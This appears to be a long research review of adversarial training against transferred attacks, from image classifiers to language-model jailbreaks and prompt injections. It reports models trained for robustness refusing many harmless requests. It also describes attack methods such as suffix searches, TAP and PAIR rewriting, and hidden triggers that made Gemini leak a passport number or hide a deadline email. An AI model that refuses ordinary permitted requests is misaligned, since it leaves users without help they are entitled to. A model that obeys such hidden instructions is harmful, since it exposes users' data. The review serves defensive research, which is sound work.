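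Later attacks transferred better. In April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues amended their paper to report that a newer attack had reduced their best model's accuracy to 22%, compared with 73% in the original tests, at practically the same budget. The new attack came from *Skip Connections Matter* (2020). It changes how the gradient flows through *skip connections*, the shortcuts that let signals bypass some of a network's layers. This made the resulting images transfer better from all eight source models in that paper's case study. Ensemble adversarial training still helped against such attacks, but the model was far less robust than the original tests had suggested.

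In the meantime, researchers managed to run single-model adversarial training with multi-step attacks on ImageNet. According to the 2020 amendment, this superseded ensemble adversarial training for both transferred and direct attacks. One-step training, which takes less compute, could also be fixed. *Fast is better than free* recommends testing the model against a multi-step attack during training and stopping if robustness collapses. The amendment reports that, with suitable step sizes, this makes the model about as robust to direct attacks as multi-step training does. Neither method needs a second model, which suggests that in 2017 the attacks made against other models were partly making up for a weak attack in the training loop.

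Training on attacks made against other models still has an advantage when the developer can predict where attacks will come from. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) is designed specifically to defend against attackers who work from publicly available models. On ImageNet it kept 62% accuracy under the strongest transferred attack, compared with 36% for the best conventional adversarially trained model, and it lost almost no accuracy on unaltered images. Its protection is narrower, however, because it does not cover an attacker who obtains the model's own weights.

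### If every developer adopts the same defence

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) studied how adversarially training one model affects the safety of others, whereas the work above concerns whether a defence protects the model that has it. They assembled 36 network designs, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The training used a variant of the multi-step method that needs less computation, with a perturbation budget of 2/255. To test transfer, they made attacks on both versions of four small designs and tried them on both versions of eight larger ones. This test used 2,000 ImageNet pictures and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

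The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a more successful attack. The first row is an average of the accuracies that Awad and colleagues list for the individual models.

| Source of the attack | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary models | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained models | 26.6% | 13.2% |

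The defence worked against attacks made using ordinary models, which cut the accuracy of adversarially trained targets by 16 points and that of ordinary targets by 45. Adversarially trained targets lost 51 points to attacks made using other adversarially trained models. This was almost exactly what ordinary targets lost to the same attacks, and the adversarially trained targets had started from a lower accuracy.

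Awad and colleagues attribute this to a shared weakness. They argue that adversarial training makes models rely on features such as an ostrich's head and legs, where ordinary models rely on feather texture, and that an attack on those shared features works on every model that uses them. This is plausible but weakly supported, since their evidence is a handful of heatmaps showing which pixels mattered to each model. The figures above also fit a simpler explanation, that attacks made on adversarially trained models work better against any model. Differences in design helped somewhat. Among adversarially trained models, convolutional networks kept 9.0% accuracy on average against attacks made on other convolutional networks, and 23.8% against attacks made on a vision transformer, which has a quite different design.

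The study's attack budget was eight times the one used in training, which is a serious weakness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that a change of 16/255 can spoil a picture badly enough to lower any model's accuracy, whether or not the models share a weakness. They recommend 4/255 and count only pictures that every model classifies correctly before the attack. Under these stricter rules, attacks still transferred within families of defences. Transfer was worst among *purifiers*, which clean up a picture before it reaches the classifier. Attacks made through one purifier succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average.

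Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, also used smaller budgets, running nine attacks across 181 models at 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. Against defended targets, even their least effective defended source model lowered accuracy by more than ordinary ones did, by an average of 1.71 points on ImageNet and 4.61 points on CIFAR-10. Against undefended targets, ordinary source models were far more effective, which is the opposite of what Awad and colleagues found. Defended models therefore probably share some weaknesses, though the large budget may have exaggerated the 13% figure.

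If every developer uses the same defence, even a modest shared weakness matters, because an attacker needs only one model with that defence, possibly a public one, to prepare attacks on all the others. Wang and colleagues add that a company gains little by switching at random between defences with the same weakness, and that designers should treat having different vulnerabilities as a security goal in its own right. Fenaux and colleagues suggest mixing defences and not revealing whether a model has one. Leaving models undefended wouldn't solve the problem, because attackers can train their own defended source model.

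### What carries over to language models

The lesson about testing applies directly to language models. A model that resists the attacks found by its developer's own search may be robust, or the search may be poor. If a jailbreak made for another model works better than anything the search has found, that is good evidence that the search is poor, just as transferred attacks exposed the weakness of Inception v3. A model in training is also less able to weaken fixed attacks made against other models, which is one argument for the pooled training that some language model developers have tried.

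The one-step attack has no direct counterpart in text because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts, so an attacker has to search through substitutions. Meade and colleagues let most of their suffix searches run for up to 24 hours, while a one-step attack on an image needs a single gradient. Searches that long make it hard to generate fresh text attacks for every batch of adversarial training, so reusing other people's attacks becomes more attractive. But the stored attacks are static, and a model trained on them can remain vulnerable to newer ones, as the 22% result shows.

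Text has no agreed budget, or limit on how much an attacker can change the input. A jailbreak can be a short suffix or a long role-play, so the set of attacks that training must cover has no clear boundary, and new jailbreaks can differ from the training examples in far more ways than new pixel changes can. Image classifiers trained with ensemble adversarial training lost most of their robustness to attacks that stayed within the budget, so a language model's developer has less reason to expect that robustness to known jailbreaks will extend to new ones.

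Deciding on the correct response is also harder for language models than for image classifiers. A slightly altered picture of an ostrich still shows an ostrich, so developers can reuse the original label. With a disguised request, they have to work out whether the underlying request is harmful, and changing a few words can change the answer. Because a language model can defeat every jailbreak by refusing everything, its training data also has to include harmless requests, some worded much like harmful ones.

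## Tuning one language model against its own attacks

The usual way to tune a single language model against jailbreaks keeps an attacker inside the training loop, as with image classifiers. The loss has to change, though, because a reply has no single correct label. *HarmBench* (2024), which combines a public benchmark with a training method, set out a version that later work builds on. In each round, the developer searches for prompts that make the current model likely to give a harmful reply, trains the model to refuse those prompts, and trains it on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful. The next search then runs against the updated model. For one adversarial prompt $x$, the loss is

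$$L = -\log\big(1-f(t\mid x)\big)\;-\;\log f(r\mid x)\;+\;L_{\text{useful}}$$

where $f(\cdot\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives a particular reply to $x$, $t$ is the harmful reply the attacker wants, and $r$ is a fixed refusal. The first term pushes the model away from the harmful reply and the second pulls it towards the refusal. Suppose that before training the harmful reply has a probability of 0.9 and the refusal 0.05, so the two terms are about 2.3 and 3.0. If training moves the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.9, the terms fall to about 0.01 and 0.1.

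The last term, $L_{\text{useful}}$, is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, which discourages blanket refusal.

### Attacks written in text

GCG, the automated search behind the 2023 suffixes, took 20 minutes to optimise a single prompt against a model with 7 billion weights on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). To save time, the HarmBench researchers avoided starting each search from scratch. Their method, R2D2, kept a pool of 180 prompts. Each round took eight prompts from the pool, improved their suffixes for five search steps against the current model, then updated the model. Every 50 rounds, the researchers reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The full 500 rounds took 16 hours on eight A100s.

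*HarmBench* applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base. GCG succeeded on 69.4% of the test requests against Zephyr and on 6.3% against the R2D2 model. The success rate of jailbreaks written by people fell from 66.5% to 13.7%. The method helped much less against TAP, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request and pursues the most promising versions. TAP's success rate fell from 67.8% to 61.9%, and that of PAIR, a simpler attack of the same type, fell from 59.1% to 47.8%. *HarmBench* suggests that broad protection may require training on several kinds of attack.

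*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reported that the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests when the chat template (the markers that surround a user's message in normal use) was switched on. Researchers had missed this problem because they tested such models for safety with the template on but for usefulness with it off. R2D2's loss of usefulness had looked small, with a score of 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, against 6.5 for Mistral's own chat version.

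*MixAT* (2025), which introduces a newer training method and retests the older ones, found that the R2D2 model answered only 30% of simple, harmless requests phrased like HarmBench's harmful ones, while Zephyr answered all of them. The R2D2 model may have learned to recognise HarmBench's phrasing as much as harmful intent. PAIR succeeded against it on 7.5% of HarmBench requests, but on 87.5% of harmful requests from another collection, XSTest, where the rate for Zephyr was 90%. Each figure comes from only 40 requests. *HarmBench* reports a much higher success rate for PAIR on its own requests, so the two papers' absolute numbers are not comparable, but the contrast within *MixAT*'s tests is hard to dismiss.

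### Attacks on embeddings and activations

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the suffix search with an attack on the model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a model looks up for each piece of text before it does anything else. Embeddings can change by small amounts, which makes the gradient methods from image research usable again. If $E(x)$ stands for the embeddings of a harmful request and $\delta$ for the attacker's change to them, each step of the attack is

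$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f(t\mid E(x)+\delta)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and a budget caps the size of $\delta$. Each attack takes ten steps. The altered embeddings generally correspond to no possible text, so nobody could type the attack. Xhonneux and colleagues wanted to know whether learning to resist it would also protect a model against real prompts.

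They trained five chat models with between 2 and 7 billion weights, using two versions of the method. CAT (continuous adversarial training) uses a loss much like HarmBench's, including the data on harmless conversations. CAPO drops that data and uses a form of preference optimisation. It compares the model $f$ with a frozen copy $f_0$ of the model before training, through the quantity

$$h=\log\frac{f(r\mid E(x)+\delta)}{f_0(r\mid x)}-\log\frac{f(t\mid E(x)+\delta)}{f_0(t\mid x)},$$

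and minimises $(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$, where $\beta$ is a constant the developer sets. The quantity $h$ grows as the model shifts from the harmful reply towards the refusal. Because the loss is lowest at a fixed value of $h$, the model gains nothing by shifting further. Xhonneux and colleagues say that this tie to the original model prevents the collapse into refusing everything.

One CAT or CAPO attack took about 1/128 as many passes through the model as an R2D2 attack, and the whole training run took 1/299 as many. The difference in money is smaller, since *MixAT* estimates the GPU cost for a 7-billion-weight model at $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2.

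Xhonneux and colleagues found that resistance to embedding attacks carried over to text attacks, including suffixes and PAIR. The later retest suggests that it carries over better to suffixes than to rewording. On Zephyr, the published CAT model reduced GCG's success rate from 85% to 5%. PAIR still succeeded on 42.5% of requests, down from 97.5%, and persuasive paraphrases on 40%, down from 87.5%. *MixAT* argues that small changes to the original request don't cover paraphrases of it.

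In *latent adversarial training* (LAT), also from 2024, an attacker changes the model's internal representations, called *activations*, during training, and the developer trains the model to behave properly anyway. The aim was to prevent failures that nobody had yet seen an example of. In the retest, results depended heavily on the model and settings. A publicly released LAT version of Llama 3 8B reduced the share of requests on which at least one attack worked from 90% to 40%, but in MixAT's own run of the public training code, it fell only to 67.5%. On Zephyr, one setting left that share at 97.5%. Another reduced it to 52.5% but also cut the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 56.2% to 22.9%, about what random guessing would score.

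*Circuit breakers*, another 2024 method, also change how a model behaves internally, but don't use an attacker during training. The developer trains the model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble those of the original model, while its activations on harmless text stay the same. If a jailbreak gets the model to start a harmful answer, its output should become incoherent before the answer is complete. The developer doesn't have to predict the attacks, but does need examples of the kinds of harmful text to block.

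### Combining paraphrases with embedding attacks

MixAT starts from a paraphrase and then attacks its embeddings. If $R(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of a request $x$, the training attacks come from the set

$$\{E(x')+\delta:\ x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The paraphrases use 40 persuasion strategies and cost less than a dollar per training run. By default, half of the training attacks start from a paraphrase and half from the plain request.

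The table compares the methods on four models. The third column gives the share of 40 harmful requests on which at least one attack succeeded. This measure is harsher than an average across attacks, but closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve. The fourth column gives the share of XSTest's 250 harmless requests that the model answered. These requests are designed to provoke false refusals, so a model would answer a larger share of harmless requests in ordinary use.

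| Model | Extra training | At least one attack worked | Harmless requests answered | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| Zephyr 7B | LAT, more protective setting | 52.5% | 38.4% | $8 |
| Zephyr 7B | MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| Zephyr 7B | MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |
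| Llama 3 8B | None | 90.0% | 98.0% | – |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 82.5% | 48.4% | $32 |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 25.0% | 40.0% | $22 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 100% | 99.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B | CAT | 92.5% | 52.4% | $57 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MixAT | 15.0% | 40.4% | $30 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5 32B | CAT | 82.5% | 42.0% | $113 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | MixAT | 7.5% | 47.2% | $53 |

Models trained with MixAT clearly resist attacks better than those trained with its predecessors, and the training takes little compute. *MixAT* also claims a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness, but this is harder to accept for the larger models. After MixAT training, the 14-billion-weight Qwen answered only two in five of the XSTest requests, and its MT-Bench score fell from 85.3 to 62.3 out of 100. Scores on multiple-choice tests hardly changed, though, and the four MixAT models still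 answered 85% to 97.5% of simple harmless requests.

The test used 40 requests, so each one changes the result by 2.5 percentage points, and the attacks involve chance. When the researchers regenerated the attacks three times, MixAT's result on Zephyr varied between 12.5% and 17.5%, and CAT's between 40% and 70%. MixAT's 74.0% for harmless requests is also uncertain, because three training runs with different random seeds gave 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4%. In a larger test on 240 requests, which left out the computationally intensive suffix attack, MixAT still did much better, with at least one attack working on 6.7% of requests, compared with 56.2% for CAT.

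In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers repeated MixAT training with attacks generated once, against the original model, instead of against the model as it changed. The share of requests on which at least one attack worked rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. This is compatible with the image results, where attacks on fixed models helped, because Tramèr and colleagues' classifiers also kept training on fresh attacks against themselves. Developers may therefore benefit from adding old attacks to fresh ones, but may get poor results if they use only old attacks.

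Adding suffixes to the mix halved Zephyr's remaining vulnerability, but because GCG is slow, the run took about eight times as much computation. Short suffixes might be enough, since *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Fu and colleagues as finding that training against suffixes of one length can protect a model against suffixes whose length grows with the square of that length. Researchers are still working out why training on embedding attacks helps protect models against text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) approaches this question through the theory of how models learn from examples in their prompts.

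### Google's tuning of Gemini 2.5

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tuned a commercial model against its own prompt injection attacks. In a typical test, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation in which an attacker has hidden instructions. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls a function that sends the user's passport number to the attacker. The success rates don't show how well the model would resist jailbreaks, because this attack requires one exact action, while a jailbreak can succeed with any of many harmful answers.

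The attacker can't see the user's earlier conversation, so the hidden text, called a *trigger*, has to work across many conversations. Before any defence was added, in every scenario tested, at least one of three automated attacks produced a trigger that worked in over 70% of conversations. A highly successful trigger cost less than $10 to make.

To build the training data, Shi and colleagues generated conversations involving many tools and kinds of private information. They then ran the three attacks: TAP, an actor–critic attack in which one model proposes triggers and another suggests improvements, and a beam search that appends random pieces of text and keeps those that help. A language model wrote thousands of variations of the successful triggers. For each successful attack, they asked the model again with a warning in the prompt, and kept the reply only if it ignored the hidden instructions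 and did what the user had asked. They fine-tuned the model on these replies and added reinforcement learning. Because the model had written the replies itself, training on them disturbed its normal behaviour less.

Shi and colleagues included the email function in training and held back the calendar function to see whether the training would generalise to it. They then ran the three attacks from scratch against Gemini 2.5, without Google's external safeguards. The figures are for the smaller Flash versions, and the attacks targeted a passport number.

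| Function and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, actor–critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, actor–critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell by about 47 percentage points. The training protected mainly against beam search, whose triggers end in odd strings of text, and TAP still worked almost every time on the function left out of training. Training and testing used the same three attack methods, so the table doesn't measure how well the model would resist an unfamiliar one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and call adversarial training necessary but not sufficient.

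They suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability partly offset the training's effect against TAP and actor–critic, attacks written in natural language. In their experience, models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, because they can also be better at following an attacker's hidden instructions.

Shi and colleagues dispute the common belief that adversarial training always makes a model worse, citing Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 1392 on a public leaderboard, level with other top models at its launch. The score makes a large loss of usefulness unlikely, but it can't isolate the effect of this training because so much else changed between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. The result is still encouraging compared with the small open models, which often refused many harmless requests after being made robust. The training data may explain some of the difference, because Gemini was trained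 to finish the user's harmless task rather than refuse.

The warning that Shi and colleagues used to generate training replies was also a strong defence by itself. It is a few sentences, placed after the untrusted text, that tell the model not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, the warning limited TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial training. On Gemini 2.5, which had that training, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time without the warning and 6.2% with it. The warning therefore helped much more than the training, and the two together worked slightly better than the warning alone. However, the warning can interfere when users want the model to share private information with someone they trust.

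### Prompts made on other models

A model tuned only on its own attacks might still resist attacks made on other models, and several of these studies tested both kinds separately. In *HarmBench*, suffixes made on other models worked on 60.9% of requests against Zephyr and on none against R2D2. TAP prompts made on other models worked on 70.2% of requests against Zephyr and still worked on 54.9% against R2D2. Attacks made directly on R2D2 had shown the same pattern, with the model stopping nearly all suffixes but few TAP prompts, so the kind of attack mattered much more for R2D2 than which model it was made on.

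The MixAT researchers made attacks on three versions of Zephyr and tried them on tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. The table gives success rates for TAP, again on 40 requests, with the direct attack in the last column.

| Target (Llama 3 8B) | Made on ordinary Zephyr | Made on CAT Zephyr | Made on MixAT Zephyr | Made on the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 17.5% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 47.5% |
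| CAT | 17.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| LAT, public version | 0.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10.0% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% |

LAT and MixAT protected Llama against prompts from a different model family without any attacks from that family in training, but the transferred prompts were already weak. Llama without extra training answered 25% of the harmful requests when the researchers asked without using an attack, which is more than any of the transferred TAP prompts achieved. MixAT remained vulnerable to direct suffix attacks, which succeeded on 22.5% of requests, while no transferred suffix worked.

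The results in the CAT row are more worrying. CAT gave Llama no extra protection against prompts made on ordinary Zephyr, and prompts made on CAT-trained Zephyr worked about twice as well on CAT-trained Llama as on ordinary Llama. PAIR showed the same pattern, with success rates of 45.0% against 22.5%. This looks like the shared weakness that Awad and colleagues reported for image classifiers. The finding needs repeating because CAT's results vary a lot from run to run, transferred suffixes showed no such effect, and the comparison covers only one pair of models.

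The Gemini case is the clearest example of why it is risky to rely on transferred attacks as a test. Before running new attacks, Shi and colleagues tried 1,799 prompts with triggers made on Gemini 2.0, using five tools that were not in the training data. The prompts succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. They write that without adaptive attacks they would have overestimated the new model's robustness. The gap between 18% and TAP's 94.6% is too large to ignore, though it is not a precise measurement because the tests used different tools and mixes of attacks.

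A transferred attack is sometimes a better test than one built against the defended model. Shi and colleagues also tried eight external defences on Gemini 2.0 against three attacks each. In 16 of the 24 combinations, an attack built against the defended model did at least as well as one built against the undefended model, but in the other eight it did worse. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defence misled the search, much as Inception v3's distorted gradients did. *MixAT* reports a possible further example, in which TAP prompts made on ordinary Zephyr worked on 25% of requests against the R2D2 model, while prompts made directly against R2D2 worked on 15%. A developer who tunes a single model therefore has reason to keep some attacks made on other models for testing, even if none go into training.

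### Raising the attacker's cost

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that many published defences fail against adaptive attacks. The usual reply is that a defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it. Shi and colleagues want training to make attacks on Gemini take more effort and to push attackers towards methods that are easier to detect, with other safeguards catching some of what gets through. They don't expect it to make Gemini immune. Most computer security works this way, and AISI's tests showed that the effort needed to beat a model's safeguards can vary widely.

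The Gemini figures support this only in part. Beam search stopped working on the calendar function, and an attacker whose trigger works half the time has to accept more failures. But finding a good trigger didn't generally take more queries. TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its best calendar trigger on Gemini 2.5, compared with 4,320 on Gemini 2.0. The actor–critic attack on email needed more queries on Gemini 2.5 (1,560, up from 540), and the trigger it found worked less often.

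How much a higher search cost deters attackers also depends on how often they have to pay it. The triggers in these tests work across many users' conversations, so an attacker can pay to find one and reuse it on many victims until Google blocks it. Doubling the cost of a $10 trigger would deter almost nobody. Higher search costs help more when each trigger works on few targets or stops working soon after its first use, and both depend on how quickly the developer notices an attack and retrains the model or updates its other safeguards.

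## Training language models on attacks collected from many models

Pooled adversarial training is roughly the language-model equivalent of ensemble adversarial training for image classifiers. The main difference is that the developer collects finished attacks instead of computing new ones during training.

### From collected attacks to a training set

The developer first gathers prompts that have succeeded on several source models and records which model each one worked on. The collection will contain many copies, because people reuse what works. A program can easily find identical prompts. To find near-copies, it converts each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and removes prompts whose lists are too close to another prompt's. The developer then groups the remaining prompts by mechanism, such as role-play or ciphers, and decides how much weight to give each source and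 each mechanism.

Each prompt also needs a correct reply. For a jailbreak this is a refusal, and for a prompt injection it is whatever the model would have done without the hidden instructions. The developer then adds harmless requests that look like attacks, paired with helpful replies.

Let $D_m$ be the attacks from source model $m$, each with its correct reply $r$, and let $B$ be the harmless requests, each with its helpful reply $y$. With $M$ source models, the training loss is

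$$L = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\frac{1}{|D_m|}\sum_{(x,r)\in D_m}\big[-\log f(r\mid x)\big]\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\big[-\log f(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $f$ is the target model's probability of giving a reply, the weights $w_m$ add up to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much the harmless requests count. Single-model tuning is the case in which the target's own attacks have a weight of 1 and all the others have 0.

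The weights matter because collections usually contain more attacks from some models than from others. If a pool has 900 attacks from model A and 100 from model B, training without weights gives A 90% of the influence. Setting both weights to 0.5 makes each attack from B count nine times as much as each attack from A. The developer can average over mechanisms within a source in the same way, so that one popular template doesn't dominate.

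There is no settled rule for choosing the weights. Angell and colleagues found that strong jailbreaks transfer better between similar models, which suggests favouring sources that resemble the target. However, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, used a different measure of similarity on 13 models and found that its rank correlation with suffix transfer was 0.91 within model families but −0.34 between families. Similarity may therefore help a developer choose among models in the same family as its own, but mislead it about other companies' models.

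### Attacks that teach the target little

An attack from elsewhere is of little use if the target already resists it. Treat the reply as a simple choice between refusing and not refusing, and let $z$ be the model's score for refusing, so that $f = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of the loss is then

$$\frac{d}{dz}\big(-\log f\big) = -(1-f).$$

A prompt that the target refuses half the time pushes the score with a strength of 0.5. A prompt that it refuses 99% of the time takes just as long to process but pushes the score with a strength of 0.01, one-fiftieth as much.

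Some collected attacks are too weak to train a robust model. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore prompt injections using simulated examples from a fixed template. The strongest adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 95% of the time. When Chen and colleagues instead searched for strong injections during training, keeping the best of 240 candidates, attack success rates were 1.5 to 14.5 times lower, depending on the attack.

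Some attacks that are strong against other models are irrelevant to the model being trained. *CounterSteer* (2026) replayed prompt injections that people had written against other models, and only 7.0% worked on a new target without the paper's own defence. The rate was low partly because the test scenario included two warnings against following injected instructions. Removing both raised it to 25.4%. Most of the collection were disguises such as encodings, which worked about 0.4% of the time. Messages that imitated the conversation's own formatting produced at least 90% of the successes on each of the two models tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. A developer who trained either model on the raw collection would therefore be training it mostly on disguises that rarely work against it.

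Chen and colleagues' training method includes a quantity that could help to sort such a pool. Let $x$ be a clean input, $x'$ the same input with an injection, $t$ the reply that obeys the attacker, $r$ the reply that does the user's task, and $f_0$ the target before training. Then

$$\Delta = \log\frac{f_0(t\mid x')}{f_0(r\mid x')}-\log\frac{f_0(t\mid x)}{f_0(r\mid x)}$$

measures how far the injection moves the target towards the attacker. Suppose that on the clean input the model is 1,000 times likelier to do the user's task than the attacker's. An injection that makes it 10 times likelier to obey the attacker has a $\Delta$ of about 9.2, while one that only reduces the 1,000 to 900 has a $\Delta$ of about 0.1. Compared with the usual preference loss, Chen and colleagues' loss gives more emphasis to examples with a large $\Delta$. They use it on attacks made during their own adversarial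 training, but nothing in the formula depends on where an attack came from.

### WildJailbreak and its harmless look-alikes

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced what was then by far the largest public set of jailbreaks for training. The researchers took prompts from two public collections of people's real conversations with chatbots, using only conversations that a moderation filter had flagged. They kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that got a harmful answer from Tulu2-7B, a lightly safety-trained model. They identified 35 tactics by hand, then used GPT-4 to label the tactics in the whole set. GPT-4 found about 105,000 uses of tactics, which the researchers reduced to 5,688 distinct clusters.

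WildTeaming uses language models to rewrite plain harmful requests with two to seven randomly chosen tactics. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, contains about 262,000 prompts with replies: 50,050 plain harmful requests, 50,050 plain harmless ones, 82,728 jailbreaks, and 78,706 harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks.

WildJailbreak pools tactics rather than attacks with a known source model. Its filters checked that each rewritten prompt was still on topic and harmful, but they didn't check whether it worked on any particular model. The dataset is therefore better evidence for the value of variety than of having many source models. The same paper also shows that some searches against a single model produce little variety. The researchers gave each method 30 tries per request against Vicuna-7B and averaged its success rates at finding one, two, three, four and five different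 working attacks. WildTeaming scored 88.1% and PAIR 59.5%. AutoDAN, an automated search that starts from human-written jailbreaks, scored 19.4% because it generally failed to find a second attack after the first.

To test WildJailbreak as training data, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples, with or without parts of the dataset. The full mixture included 50,000 examples of each of the four types. In the table, DAN is a separate set of human-written jailbreak templates. Lower is better for all figures.

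| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests that worked | DAN jailbreaks that worked | WildJailbreak jailbreaks that worked | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Plain requests only, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks and look-alikes only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
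| Plain harmful requests and jailbreaks only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Jailbreaks only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |

The model trained only on harmful examples refused more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. A developer who relied on XSTest would have missed this, because that model refused 10.0% of XSTest's harmless requests, close to the 8.8% refused by the model trained on all four types of examples. XSTest's requests are plainly worded, so they don't test whether a model has started to refuse anything phrased like a jailbreak.

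The look-alikes also seem to have made the model safer. Adding them to the jailbreaks cut the success rate of DAN templates from 44.3% to 16.0%. One possible explanation is that a model trained only on harmful jailbreaks learns to recognise their style, which new jailbreaks may not share. Harmless prompts in the same style would force it to learn to identify what the prompt is asking for.

DAN is the more informative of the two jailbreak tests. The WildJailbreak test prompts came from the same process as the training data, so a success rate of 1.7% is weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks. The tests in the table also used fixed prompts, so they don't measure how the model would do against an adaptive attacker. The safety data did little harm to the model's usefulness. Compared with adding no safety data, the full mixture raised the MT-Bench score from 5.84 to 6.29 out of 10 and lowered the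 score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, from 75.9% to 74.6%. Even 2,000 safety examples helped considerably, but the researchers needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples, before the model responded properly to more than 95% of requests.

More recent work suggests that attacks collected on one model can help to train another. *Active Attacks* (2025) periodically safety-tuned the model under attack, so that the search had to find new kinds of prompt. It reports that the resulting dataset was also useful for tuning larger models that weren't involved in the search. Chen and colleagues have published the injections from their adversarial training, and report that training on them, without generating any new attacks, made success rates 2.5 to 22.5 times lower. A varied set of attacks from one well-searched model may therefore do much to protect other models.

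### What the Gray Swan competitions found

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public competitions in which people attack anonymised models for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes one held in March and April 2025 and sponsored by AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one.

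| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successful attacks kept for re-testing | 4,700 | 2,679 |

In both competitions, the models acted as agents, using tools such as email or a shop's ordering system. Participants in the 2025 competition could attack by talking to the agent or by hiding instructions in material it read. The later competition allowed only hidden instructions, and an attack generally counted only if the agent's final message to the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. In one scenario, the attacker had to make an email assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from its summary.

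Both papers report that attacks transfer more often from robust models to weak ones than from weak models to robust ones. Dziemian and colleagues give the clearest figures. The most robust model in their competition was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, on which 0.5% of attempts succeeded. When they re-ran the 44 attacks in their set that had beaten it, 44% to 81% worked on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked 12% to 69% of the time on other models. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's less robust Qwen3 VL 235B worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

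The asymmetry is probably real, since it appears in two competitions with different models, but the 44% to 81% range may be too high. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Those scenarios were presumably easier, so any attack would do better in them on any model, and the transfer figures don't separate this effect from the quality of the attacks. Participants could also adapt a successful attack for use on the next model. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model, although attacks often failed when repeated, even on the model they had originally worked on.

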